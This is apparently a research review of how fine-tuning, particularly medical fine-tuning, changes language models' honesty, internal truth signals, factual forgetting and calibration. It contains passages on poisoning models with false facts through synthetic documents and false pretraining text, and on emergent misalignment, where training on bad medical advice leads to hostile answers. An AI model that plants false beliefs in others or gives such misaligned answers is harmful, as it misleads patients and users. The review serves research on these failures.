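The table averages both measures over five benchmarks of unanswerable questions. It includes a second model, which Shi and colleagues fine-tuned on the MedMCQA medical exam questions. The averages for the two fine-tuned models come from the individual scores they report.

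| Model | F1 | Refusal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on HotpotQA | 52.0% | 31.1 |
| … then trained to say "I don't know" | 70.6% | 33.4 |
| … or with selected neurons restored | 72.8% | 42.6 |
| Fine-tuned on MedMCQA | 57.2% | 34.6 |
| … then trained to say "I don't know" | 67.0% | 23.7 |
| … or with selected neurons restored | 73.0% | 46.2 |

Training the medical model to say "I don't know" raised its F1 by ten points but shrank its refusal gap by eleven. It declined more questions overall and became worse at choosing which ones to decline. The HotpotQA model had the same problem on questions about non-existent concepts, with an F1 of 68.3% and a refusal gap of 8.9 points after retraining. If half of those questions were unanswerable, it declined about 98% of the unanswerable ones and 89% of the answerable ones. These figures come from the full retraining on thousands of examples,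 so the first 60 steps may have had a more selective effect. Still, a rebound in honesty means little unless the refusal gap also rises.

### Repairing the readout

The neuron restoration in the table is a repair method that Shi and colleagues built on their diagnosis. A neuron here is a group of weights within a layer. The method has four steps:

1. Take 128 examples of honest behaviour and 128 from the fine-tuning task. For each neuron, measure how sensitive the model's loss is to its weights, which gives one score for honesty (s_hon) and one for the task (s_task).
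2. Rank the neurons in each layer by s_hon × log(s_hon / s_task), which favours neurons that matter for honesty and little for the task, and keep the top half.
3. Find the 40% of layers in which fine-tuning moved these neurons the furthest, and reset the neurons there to their values before fine-tuning. This changes about 20% of the model's parameters.
4. Adjust the reset weights so that each layer's output on the honesty examples moves closer to that of the starting model. Without this step the old and new weights fit together badly.

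The procedure took about four minutes and raised both measures of honesty. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell only from 30.65% to 30.30%, so the model largely kept its new skill.

The choice of neurons matters less than the method's logic implies. In the MedMCQA model, restoring randomly chosen neurons and then applying the same adjustment raised the average refusal gap from 34.6 to 40.4 points, about half the improvement from restoring the selected neurons. The repair also copies weights from the starting model, so its success shows that those weights support honest answers, which was already clear. It is weaker evidence that the fine-tuned model still held the necessary information. The transferred probes remain the main evidence for that.

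The MedMCQA results also need caution. Shi and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model reached 10.3% accuracy on these medical questions, but guessing among the four options should score about 25%. The main paper describes the measure only as accuracy on the test set. The scoring may have required the exact text of an answer, or the model may have failed to follow the format.

For comparison, *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) reports 54.6% on MedMCQA for an eight-billion-weight medical model built on Llama 3. The 10.3% cannot be an ordinary exam score from a competent specialist model. At most, it shows that the repair left performance on the task unchanged, at 10.33%.

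Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and scored answers by their overlap with a reference answer. Their main tables include no honesty results for BioASQ. They describe probing hidden states only for HotpotQA, a general question set, so their evidence from medical fine-tuning is about the model's behaviour and not its hidden states.

One comparison in their results bears on medical content. The HotpotQA and MedMCQA models were fine-tuned from the same starting model, and the medical one scored slightly better on both measures before any repair. This fits the idea that the damage comes from training a model to always answer, whatever the subject. It is only a hint, because the two datasets differ in format as well as subject, and all five honesty benchmarks are general. The main results table also omits the starting model, so we can't tell from it how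 much fine-tuning on either dataset reduced honesty.

### From hidden state to answer

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tests the readout more closely, again in general models. It covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions. In the main task, a model judged whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock compared linear probes with the models' own answers, using the difference in log probability between "AI" and "human" as a graded answer so that both could be given an AUROC and compared directly. The study reports a related measure, d′ = √2 × z(AUROC), where z converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal curve. A d′ of zero means chance, and a negative value means that the answers rank the texts the wrong way round.

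The probes separated human from AI text well. Their median scores correspond to AUROCs of about 0.83 for short chat messages, 0.97 for newspaper articles and over 0.99 for textbook summaries. The models' answers were often no better than chance, and post-training lowered their scores by an average of 0.34 on the d′ scale. Starting from chance, a drop of that size would lower the AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.41. Qwen3 8B did especially badly on newspaper articles after post-training, with the AUROC of its answers falling from about 0.40 to 0.24. This means it tended to rate the human articles as more AI-like than the AI ones.

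This is stronger than a finding that models are biased towards one answer. A general bias against answering "AI" would lower the scores of all texts equally, so their order and the AUROC would not change. The order can reverse only if the readout weighs some features of the text in the wrong direction.

Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did as well as the authorship probes or better, so the hidden states may contain little more than a record of style. The German texts cannot be shared, so Laubrock repeated the central analyses on a public set of true and false statements, including negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

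Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, correcting the answers of several base models that had answered poorly. Probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, both before and after post-training. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged these statements perfectly. In the two Gemma 3 base models, the words "True" and "False" together received only 18% and 25% of the probability, so part of the improvement may have been learning to answer in the expected form.

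To locate these changes, Laubrock copied hidden states from one version of a model into another at chosen layers and positions in the prompt. A language model processes text from left to right, so information about a statement can reach the answer only through the tokens that come after it. From about the middle layers onwards, copying the states at those later tokens transferred the change in the answers, but copying the statement's own states did not. In earlier layers, the statement's own states also contributed to the repair in all four models tested, strongly in one. Post-training therefore mainly changed the readout, but it also changed the representation.

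Laubrock then ran a training experiment to see what determines the direction of such a change. It fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on five versions of the data, all containing the same 20,000 conversations. One version had nothing added. Three added about 2,000 judgments of authorship on news texts, with correct labels in one version, random labels in another, and labels based on a stereotype about formal language in the third. The last added an unrelated yes-or-no judgment about the same texts.

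Adding the correct labels, which made up about 9% of the training examples, improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed its answers on chat messages. The answers on chats followed a probe that Laubrock had fitted to news texts in the base model, and the features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats. The probes at the text positions changed little.

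Fine-tuning on a small set of judgments can redirect the readout while the hidden states look almost the same, and the new readout may fail on another kind of text. For instance, a medical model that learned to judge claims from textbook questions could do worse on claims in patients' own words. Nobody has yet run this experiment with medical statements.

### Traces of the training itself

All of this evidence depends on what the probe compares. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) shows how a change in the probe's score can mislead. Zolfaghari used LoRA to fine-tune two versions of each of five general models (1.4 to 9 billion weights), one on correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and the other on plausible wrong answers. Probes then separated the hidden states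 of the "honest" version from those of the "dishonest" one.

After fine-tuning, the AUROC reached 1.0 within the first three layers in four of the five models. Before fine-tuning, the same procedure gave at best 0.72 to 0.84. This increase may not mean that training on falsehoods sharpened an internal distinction between honest and dishonest answers.

A control experiment undermines that conclusion. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions of each model on random subsets of data that had nothing to do with honesty. A probe distinguished the two versions with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. LoRA training leaves its own trace in the hidden states, and a probe that compares two differently trained models can detect it whatever the data contained.

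The trace's direction was nearly perpendicular to the "honesty" direction, with cosine similarities mostly below 0.05. But removing the trace raised the honesty probe's loss by 4% to 23%, so the two are not fully independent. The honesty direction was also fragile, as its AUROC dropped to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely above chance, on reworded versions of the same kind of question. Adding the direction to a model's hidden states gave no clear result, partly because adding larger amounts often turned the output into repeated fragments.

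Zolfaghari warns that the high scores show only that training reorganised the hidden states around the difference in the data, not that a model trained on wrong answers still holds the right ones and suppresses them. This is less of a problem for Du and colleagues and for Shi and colleagues, whose probes separate statements or questions within one model. A trace that training leaves on all of that model's hidden states can't help a probe tell one statement or question from another. The failure on reworded questions is a concern for every study, since a probe that works only on familiar phrasing would be weak evidence about a model that must handle clinical notes and patients' messages.

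### Medical models

Internal comparisons of medical models with their starting models do exist, but they have not measured truth. Tanwar and colleagues studied three medical models: one built on Llama 3 8B, one on Qwen2.5 7B and MediPhi, which Microsoft's Phi-3.5 chat model served as the starting point for. They ran 100 million tokens of biomedical articles through each model and recorded which neurons were active in each layer. For a layer with d neurons, they wrote the pattern as a string z of ones (active) and zeros (inactive) and computed

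Δ = edit distance(z_start, z_medical) / d

The distance was small in every layer of all three pairs, although it rose sharply in the final layers in the Llama family. The weights of the medical and starting models were also very similar. Tanwar and colleagues conclude that medical fine-tuning changes only a small part of the model's representations.

Their measure, edit distance, may understate the change because a shifted pattern scores as nearly the same. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another, so 010101 and 101010 have a distance of only 2 even though they differ in all six positions. Each position stands for a particular neuron, so counting the neurons that switched on or off would be more appropriate.

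A small change can also have large effects. When Tanwar and colleagues silenced the top 1% of the neurons they had identified, performance on medical tests fell by 20% on average. When they removed the weight changes from fine-tuning, average accuracy on ten medical tests fell from 72.4% to 25.3% for the Llama-based model but only from 79.3% to 78.9% for MediPhi. Models with similar weights and activation patterns can therefore behave very differently, and the similarity doesn't show whether true and false medical claims are still as easy to separate.

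Two truth-probing studies come closer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested two medical models with their three-way probe, the eight-billion-weight Med42 and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) included the same two models in their stability tests. Both studies cover statements about drugs, but their main results pool the medical and general models because neither study was designed to measure the effect of medical training.

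For each model, Dies and colleagues list the layer at which true statements about drugs are easiest to separate from the rest. It is layer 17 of 32 in the Llama 3 base model, 16 in Med42 and 19 in Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, so medical training does not seem to have moved the signal far through the network. This rough comparison does not measure how strong the signal is. The pairing of base and medical models is also uncertain, because the table names the base model as Llama 3 but gives the release date of Llama 3.1.

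The more serious gap is that neither study includes Llama 3 8B Instruct, the general chat model of the same generation as the medical models. The medical models differ from the base model in chat training as well as medical content. Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but it comes from a different underlying release. A difference in probe scores could therefore come from the medical content, the chat training, or the release.

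No published study appears to have fit a truth probe to a general chat model and applied it unchanged to a medical model made from it or from the same base. Mishra and colleagues probed medical questions in 2026, but only in general models. Researchers could run this test now with Llama 3 8B Instruct and both medical models, which are openly available. The drug dataset includes the invented drugs needed to test whether a medical model still separates "false" from "neither". If the original probe did worse on the medical model, fitting a second probe directly to that model would show whether the truth direction had moved or the information was gone.

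## Training experiments with new facts and false facts

Comparing two models that are already trained can show that something changed, but seldom why. Researchers can identify the cause if they choose the training content and vary one factor at a time, such as the share of facts the model did not already know. Most of these experiments use general knowledge, and a few use medical content.

Training experiments have found three kinds of harm. A model may forget a fact, such as which hormone lowers blood sugar. It may adopt a false one, such as "Insulin raises blood sugar". Or it may stop telling real things from invented ones and treat the made-up drug quorvaxin as real. A test for one kind of harm can miss the other two.

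### Learning new facts and forgetting old ones

Researchers need to know which facts are new to a model before they can measure the effect of training on them. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted general-knowledge questions by how well one model, a base version of Google's PaLM 2, could already answer them. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they recorded its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers.

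| Category | How the model answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Its most likely answer is always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Its most likely answer is sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Its most likely answer is never right, but some samples are | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the known ones quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on test questions usually peaked after five to ten passes over the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. It then declined as the model learned the rest. A simple equation fitted the results well:

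accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half the examples are unknown, the equation gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both halves. In the most extreme case, a model trained only on unknown facts had an accuracy of 95.6% on highly known test questions at the best stopping point, but 55.8% after 50 passes.

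The new facts were all true, so accurate training data can make a model less accurate about other things. Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training early or removing the unknown examples limited the harm, but neither helps much when a developer wants the model to learn new medical facts.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, followed this up with newer models and a cleaner comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts kept out of training. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first pass or two, as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it absorbed the new facts. A control model trained only on known facts stayed stable, finishing at 95.8%, so fine-tuning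 in itself did not cause the drop. Two larger models, with seven and eight billion weights, showed the same pattern.

They also tried training only some of the weights. In the table, "attention" refers to the parts of the network that move information between tokens, and "feed-forward" to the parts that process each token separately.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still right |
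|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention weights protected old knowledge because the model learned almost nothing new. That could suit a developer who wants a medical model to follow a format, such as a discharge summary, without learning facts from the examples.

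### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues tested three explanations for the forgetting. The first is that fine-tuning teaches the model to answer every question, even when it doesn't know the answer. The second is that the model runs out of capacity to store facts. The third is that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations.

To separate the possible causes, the researchers taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points from its peak for the realistic names, but by no more than 4 points for the identifiers. If the cause were a habit of answering or a lack of capacity, both kinds should have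 done similar damage.

They then replaced parts of the realistic names with pieces of identifiers to create names with intermediate similarity to real cities, and taught the model 10,000 facts of each type. They measured this similarity in the hidden states before any fine-tuning.

| Type of name | Average similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
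| Name with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation treats factual recall as a memory that links a key, the hidden representation of a subject, to an answer. A training step on a new fact changes the scores for an old one by roughly

change = learning rate × answer term × (k_new · k_old)

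where k_new and k_old are the two keys, and the answer term depends on which answers are involved. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the two keys are similar. These small pushes add up over many new facts. An old fact is lost when a wrong answer overtakes the right one, so facts that the model recalls with a wide margin are safer. The theory predicts which conditions should cause more forgetting but not how much.

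Drug names could be especially vulnerable to this kind of interference. Related drugs share stems by design, as enalapril, lisinopril and ramipril do, so a new drug's key may be close to those of older drugs in its family. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test drug names, but a developer could check how similar the keys are before training.

Their main remedy is self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then continued on known and new facts together with the loss

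L = L_task + λ × KL(copy ‖ model)

The first term is the usual next-token loss. The second measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the copy's, and λ sets its weight. With the second term added, accuracy on held-out facts fell only about 2 points from its peak, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. LoRA and several other ways of restricting changes to the weights left accuracy on held-out facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

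The remedies also worked on more ordinary data. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the small model on 15,000 general instruction examples, held-out factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

Forgetting in these experiments means that the model stops giving an answer it used to give. The fact may still be in the weights but harder to recall, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge. Shi and colleagues similarly found that the signal for unanswerable questions survived when the model stopped expressing it. But Kaplan and colleagues did see changes inside the model. At a middle layer, the representations of held-out places drifted by about 5% while the model learned the format. The drift rose to about 11% as the model learned realistic names, but stayed near 5% with random identifiers or self-distillation. They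 did not probe whether true and false statements about those places were still separable.

An experiment with much smaller models supports the interference explanation. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained networks from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. When they fine-tuned a network on new people, its recall of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Further training on a subset of the original people caused no such loss. Mixing original biographies into the new data reduced the final damage but did not prevent the early drop.

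The attention patterns stayed stable throughout, and a toy network without attention forgot in much the same way. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that new entries in the feed-forward memory corrupt existing ones, which fits the finding that training only the attention layers is safe. The damage came much sooner than in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, possibly because early gains from learning a question format hid some losses there, while the biography networks had no new format to learn. The default network had only 44 million weights outside its token embeddings, so a large medical model may collapse at a different speed.

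### Replacing a true answer with a false one

A model that learns a false fact may state it as readily as the true one. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied this in *Layer of Truth* using continued pretraining. They paired each question with a right answer and a plausible wrong one, such as "insomnia" and "narcolepsy" for the inability to sleep. They then wrote the answers into texts styled as news, encyclopedia entries, forum posts, social media and academic prose, and varied the share of texts that contained the wrong answer. They used four sizes of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

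Their measure of preference compares the log probabilities of the two answers after the same prompt x:

ΔLL = log p(correct answer | x) − log p(false answer | x)

If a model gives "insomnia" a probability of 0.6 and "narcolepsy" 0.2, ΔLL is log 3, or about 1.1. If training reverses the two probabilities, ΔLL becomes −1.1. Unlike accuracy, ΔLL can show a model's preference for the truth weakening before its answer changes.

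The models' answers shifted with exposure. The last column shows a related measure, the gap between the scores of the correct and false answers near the final layer of the 36-layer model with three billion weights.

| Share of texts with the false answer | Responses giving the false answer | Average score gap in late layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 |
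| 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% | about −7.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for all exposure levels from 50% up, but the detailed results show it only at 90% and above.

Ambiguous responses, which matched neither answer, typically stayed between 25% and 35%. Churina and colleagues infer that false training text replaces facts without making the model more uncertain. But ambiguous responses are only a rough measure of uncertainty, because they also include badly formatted output. Still, a developer watching for an increase in hesitant answers would have seen no warning.

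These proportions are close to what next-token training should produce. A model that matched its training text would give the false answer a probability of 10% when a tenth of the texts contained it and 90% when nine-tenths did, so ΔLL would be about 2.2 in the first case and −2.2 in the second. When the two answers were equally common in the training text, the models gave the false one in only about 30% of responses, which suggests that their earlier knowledge still affected their answers. On this reading, the objective rewards whichever claim appears more often, and a claim's truth affects the result only through what the model learned before.

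The change appeared mainly in late layers, from about layer 25 of 36 in the three-billion-parameter model when at least half of the texts were false. To test whether the change could be reversed, Churina and colleagues copied a hidden state from the clean model into the poisoned one at the last token of the prompt. They counted a fact as rescued if ΔLL was negative before the copy but not after. At best, this rescued 56.8% of the poisoned facts. It worked less well for facts on which the model was more strongly biased toward the false answer.

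This partial rescue does not show that the poisoned model still encoded the correct answer, because the copied state came from the clean model. Late layers would also look important in this test anyway, because a state copied from a late layer already contains the results of most of the clean model's computation. Probing the poisoned model's own hidden states for the correct answer would be more informative.

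Results on standard tests were mixed. Scores fell sharply on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but scores on TruthfulQA and a test of helpfulness and harmlessness did not change significantly in six of eight comparisons. Training can therefore replace specific facts in a model without clearly lowering its TruthfulQA score.

The experiment exaggerates the conditions of ordinary medical training. It covers only 52 items, and its largest model has seven billion parameters. The training text contained only statements about those items, whereas a false claim in a real medical corpus would appear among millions of unrelated sentences. The results show how a model responds to conflicting claims about the same fact, but not how few false articles could mislead a model trained on a whole medical archive.

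### False documents and apparent credibility

Researchers can also implant a single false fact through synthetic document fine-tuning, in which they write thousands of documents that assume the fact is true and train a model on them as if they were ordinary text. One of the five falsehoods implanted in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) concerned the US regulator's approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. Using fewer documents, or mixing in unrelated text, weakened the trace that training left inside the model but also affected how far the model adopted the falsehood. An experiment on undiluted false documents is therefore a poor guide to the effect of training on a mixed corpus.

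There is evidence that adopting a false fact changes a model's internal processing as well as its answers. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a tool that translates hidden states into the words they point towards, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten. When the starting model, Qwen3 8B, read a false statement, the average count in the middle layers was 0.534, compared with 0.007 for a true one. In models trained on documents about a particular false fact, the count for that fact was 0.006, about the same as the starting model's count for a true statement.

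For false facts that those models had not been trained on, the count was 0.324. The sign of falsehood was still present, but weaker than in the starting model. Training on one falsehood may therefore weaken a model's response to others, although counting words measures this only indirectly.

Medical archives contain retracted papers, outdated guidelines and discussions of discredited treatments, so it matters whether a model learns less from a doubtful source. *Believe It or Not* (2025) suggests that the difference is small. Making the training documents look more or less credible had little effect on how strongly models adopted a false fact, although they adopted it somewhat less strongly when everyday language replaced technical language. It mattered more that the documents agreed with one another and stated the false fact directly.

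These results don't show whether an explicit label, such as a retraction notice, would stop a model from adopting the claim, because a label is a different signal from an unreliable-looking source. Researchers could test this by training matching models on the same false papers with and without such notices. Without that evidence, developers would be safer leaving out papers they know were retracted than relying on a notice at the top.

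### Treating invented things as real

Training on false documents can also damage a model's judgment about things the documents never mention. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3 8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. They asked questions such as "Is orrenite real or fictional?" (orrenite is an invented mineral) and recorded the probability of the answer "real". Their score is the average probability for real things minus the average for unreal ones, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none.

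| | Starting model | After training on one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "real" for real things | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Probability of "real" for invented things | 0.008 | 0.343 |
| Separation | 0.938 | 0.620 |

The models still recognised real things, but they also accepted far too many invented ones as real. Their scores on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than the margin of error. They could still mostly tell famous fictional names, such as Hogwarts, from real ones, with the separation falling only from 0.992 to 0.925.

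Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this failure reality drift and found larger effects. They trained Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B on documents about an invented company's AI system with unusual behaviour, such as a hidden concern for animal welfare. They then asked the models about unrelated people, places, companies and objects, including real objects such as insulin and penicillin. In Qwen, the gap between real and made-up things fell from 87 percentage points to 31. The assigned probability that Harry Potter was real rose from 1% to 55%.

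These figures come from the probabilities of two set answers, which can differ from what a model would write. Nutter and colleagues also let the Qwen models complete the sentence freely and had another model judge the result. On this measure, the trained models treated famous fictional things as real 30% of the time, compared with 53% on the first measure. For invented names, the two methods nearly agreed, at 58% and 60%, so the failure on those names is the more secure finding.

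To measure the change inside the models, Nutter and colleagues fitted linear probes to unrelated factual statements and applied them to statements that something exists. In Qwen, the gap in probe scores between real and made-up things shrank from 30 points to 10, mainly because scores for real things fell. The gap in the model's answers also shrank, but because scores for made-up things rose.

They also tested whether probes trained on the starting models still worked after further training. The probe's AUROC for separating real from fictional fell from 0.84 to 0.65 in Qwen, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 in the larger Llama model. The Qwen result is the clearest case so far of further training disrupting an internal distinction close to the "neither" category.

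The effect depends greatly on when in training the model sees the documents. Nutter and colleagues also trained a base version of Qwen on the documents, mixed with ordinary web text, and taught it to follow instructions afterwards. That model accepted the invented company as real but rated unrelated made-up things only 5 points higher than a control did. Training the base model on the documents and adding the resulting weight changes to the finished chat model also helped in most settings. This left Qwen with a 70-point gap between its ratings of real and made-up things, compared with 31 points after training the chat model directly.

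Putting a short tag in front of every training document, and excluding the tag from the loss, also reduced the drift. In the models trained directly, the probability of "real" for made-up things fell from 59% to 28%, still far above the starting model's roughly 6%. But the tag also weakened the models' intended behaviour.

BioMistral's developers continued pretraining a model that already followed instructions, and that order caused the most drift in these experiments. But BioMistral was trained on real papers, and neither study shows what accurate text would do. The harm might come from the falsehoods themselves, or from thousands of confidently worded documents about unfamiliar names, in which case accurate documents about unfamiliar drugs would also cause it. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on documents about invented drugs and another on an equal number about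 real drugs it doesn't know, then asking both about a third set of invented drugs.

### Training on bad medical advice

Fine-tuning a model on examples that are harmful in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, sometimes makes it give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Nutter and colleagues reproduced it by training Qwen3 14B on conversations in which the assistant gave bad medical advice. They then asked the model eight harmless questions, 100 times each, and had another model grade the answers. On average, 15% of the answers were coherent but misaligned.

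For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, with correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on any of the incorrect sets caused substantial misalignment, and the subtle errors caused slightly more than the obvious ones. This is a concern for medical datasets because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

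Mixing in ordinary data can weaken the effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), two models with eight and nine billion weights showed negligible misalignment on unrelated questions after training on an equal mix of bad medical advice and general chat. The chat data probably helped, but when risky financial advice replaced the medical advice in the same mix, one of the two models still gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

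Correcting errors seems to work better than removing them. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples had little measurable effect. Replacing the same examples with corrected answers cut misalignment by about a third and improved the model's answers to other medical questions. Rewording the examples without correcting them showed no clear benefit, so the improvement seems to come from the corrections. For a model that had already learned the bad advice, a short round of training on corrections worked better than the same amount of training on general chat.

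All of these results concern behaviour. A model that gives bad advice may have learned it as fact, or it may have learned to act as a careless adviser while still representing the right answer. Comparing probe results for true and false medical statements before and after training would help distinguish these cases.

### Training on claims the model already represents as true

If unfamiliar facts cause forgetting, data that agree with a model's existing knowledge should be safer. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) goes further and uses the model's own hidden states to choose the data. The method has four steps:

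1. Ask the model to write about a subject several times, and split each text into single claims.
2. Use a probe on a middle layer to predict which claims are true.
3. Remove the rest and join the remaining claims into a new text, or substitute a refusal if none remain.
4. Fine-tune the model on the results.

One of the three subject areas was definitions of medical terms, with 500 terms for training and 100 for testing. The table shows the percentage of claims in the models' answers that were supported by Wikipedia, according to a separate checking model. To make the comparison fair, the researchers matched the number of claims across the training sets.

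| Training data | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.6 | 43.6 | 33.2 |
| Wikipedia text | 56.8 | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| Wikipedia text, filtered by the probe | 64.1 | 54.8 | 54.7 |
| Model's own text, claims chosen at random | 41.1 | 47.9 | 41.2 |
| Model's own text, checked against Wikipedia | 60.9 | 54.6 | 57.9 |
| Model's own text, filtered by the probe | 68.8 | 60.7 | 65.1 |

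Filtering by the probe gave the best result for every model, even though some of the claims it kept were wrong. It also improved the Wikipedia text, where every claim was assumed to be correct, apparently by removing claims that did not match what the model already represented as true. These results are evidence that medical fine-tuning need not make a model less truthful. Plain Wikipedia text also raised the medical scores, but it lowered two of the three models' scores on book and film plots.

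Much of the improvement came from the model making fewer claims. Before training, Llama 2's medical answers contained an average of about 68 claims, roughly 23 supported and 45 unsupported. After training on its own filtered text, they contained about nine, of which six were supported. The model also declined to answer about 17% of the time, which it had never done before training. Brevity doesn't explain the whole improvement, because training on equally short texts with randomly chosen claims helped much less.

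The evaluation may overstate how well the probe works, because the same checking model labeled the data used to fit the probe and scored the final answers. The probe could have learned some of the checking model's mistakes. The three models tested also date from 2023 and early 2024. A more basic limit for medicine is that training a model on its own text can't teach it about a drug it has never encountered. A developer who needs to add that knowledge still has to train on unfamiliar facts and check what the model forgets.

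## Calibration of specialist models compared with general ones

A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Many medical models are overconfident, but so are many general ones, so a medical model's calibration score alone shows little about the effect of specialist training. The best evidence comes from comparing a medical model with a closely related general model, or from testing one model before and after fine-tuning.

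Researchers use the word "confidence" for different measurements. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to its answer, such as the letter B on a multiple-choice question. Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. Some researchers ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers agree. A model could give the letter B a probability of 60% and then write that it is 95% sure, so a finding about one measure may not hold for another.

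### A medical model and its general relative

Of the comparisons between medical and general models, Keng and Sun's comes closest to isolating the effect of medical training. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general chat model, with UltraMedical, a version of it fine-tuned on medical data, so the two models have the same architecture and size.

Both tests use terms from patients' health records. In one, the model sees a term in its original note and must pick the right definition from five similar ones. In the other, it must decide whether the term is jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. The table gives accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

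| Test | Questions | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a definition | 1,495 | 76.1% (73.8–78.2) | 74.1% (71.8–76.3) |
| Identifying jargon | 2,990 | 58.8% (57.0–60.6) | 53.1% (51.3–54.9) |

The medical model may be no worse at the definition test, since the intervals overlap and the gap shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3 when Keng and Sun removed the instruction to act as a clinical assistant. There is stronger evidence that it is worse at identifying jargon, where it scored 4 to 9 points lower across five versions of the prompt.

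They measured confidence by the token probabilities of the answer letters. When they plotted accuracy against confidence, the general model was closer to perfect calibration on both tests. UltraMedical's accuracy fell short of its confidence mainly when its confidence was high, which is when a user would be most inclined to trust it.

On the jargon test, UltraMedical was wrong and the general model right on 368 questions, and in 367 of them UltraMedical had labelled an ordinary term as jargon. The general model was wrong and UltraMedical right on 197, and in 196 of them the general model had missed real jargon. UltraMedical therefore answered "jargon" on 563 of the 565 questions where the models disagreed, so almost the entire difference between them is a shift towards that answer.

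UltraMedical was also surer of its mistakes. A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability, and for two options a gap of m between their logits gives the higher one a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e^−m)

The average gap was 3.04, equivalent to about 95% confidence, on the errors that only UltraMedical made, and 1.64, or about 84%, on those that only the general model made.

But some of the 367 errors may not be errors. All the terms came from a dataset in which medical experts had marked words that people with a seventh-grade education or less would find difficult. Keng and Sun then relabelled a term as ordinary if a text-comparison program found its medical definition close enough to an everyday dictionary meaning. By this standard, UltraMedical got "vaccination" wrong. The definition test does not depend on the relabelling, so its calibration curve is the better evidence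 that UltraMedical is overconfident.

To find out what had changed inside the model, Keng and Sun divided each answer's score among 1,056 components, made up of attention heads and feed-forward blocks:

score = Σ wⱼ sⱼ

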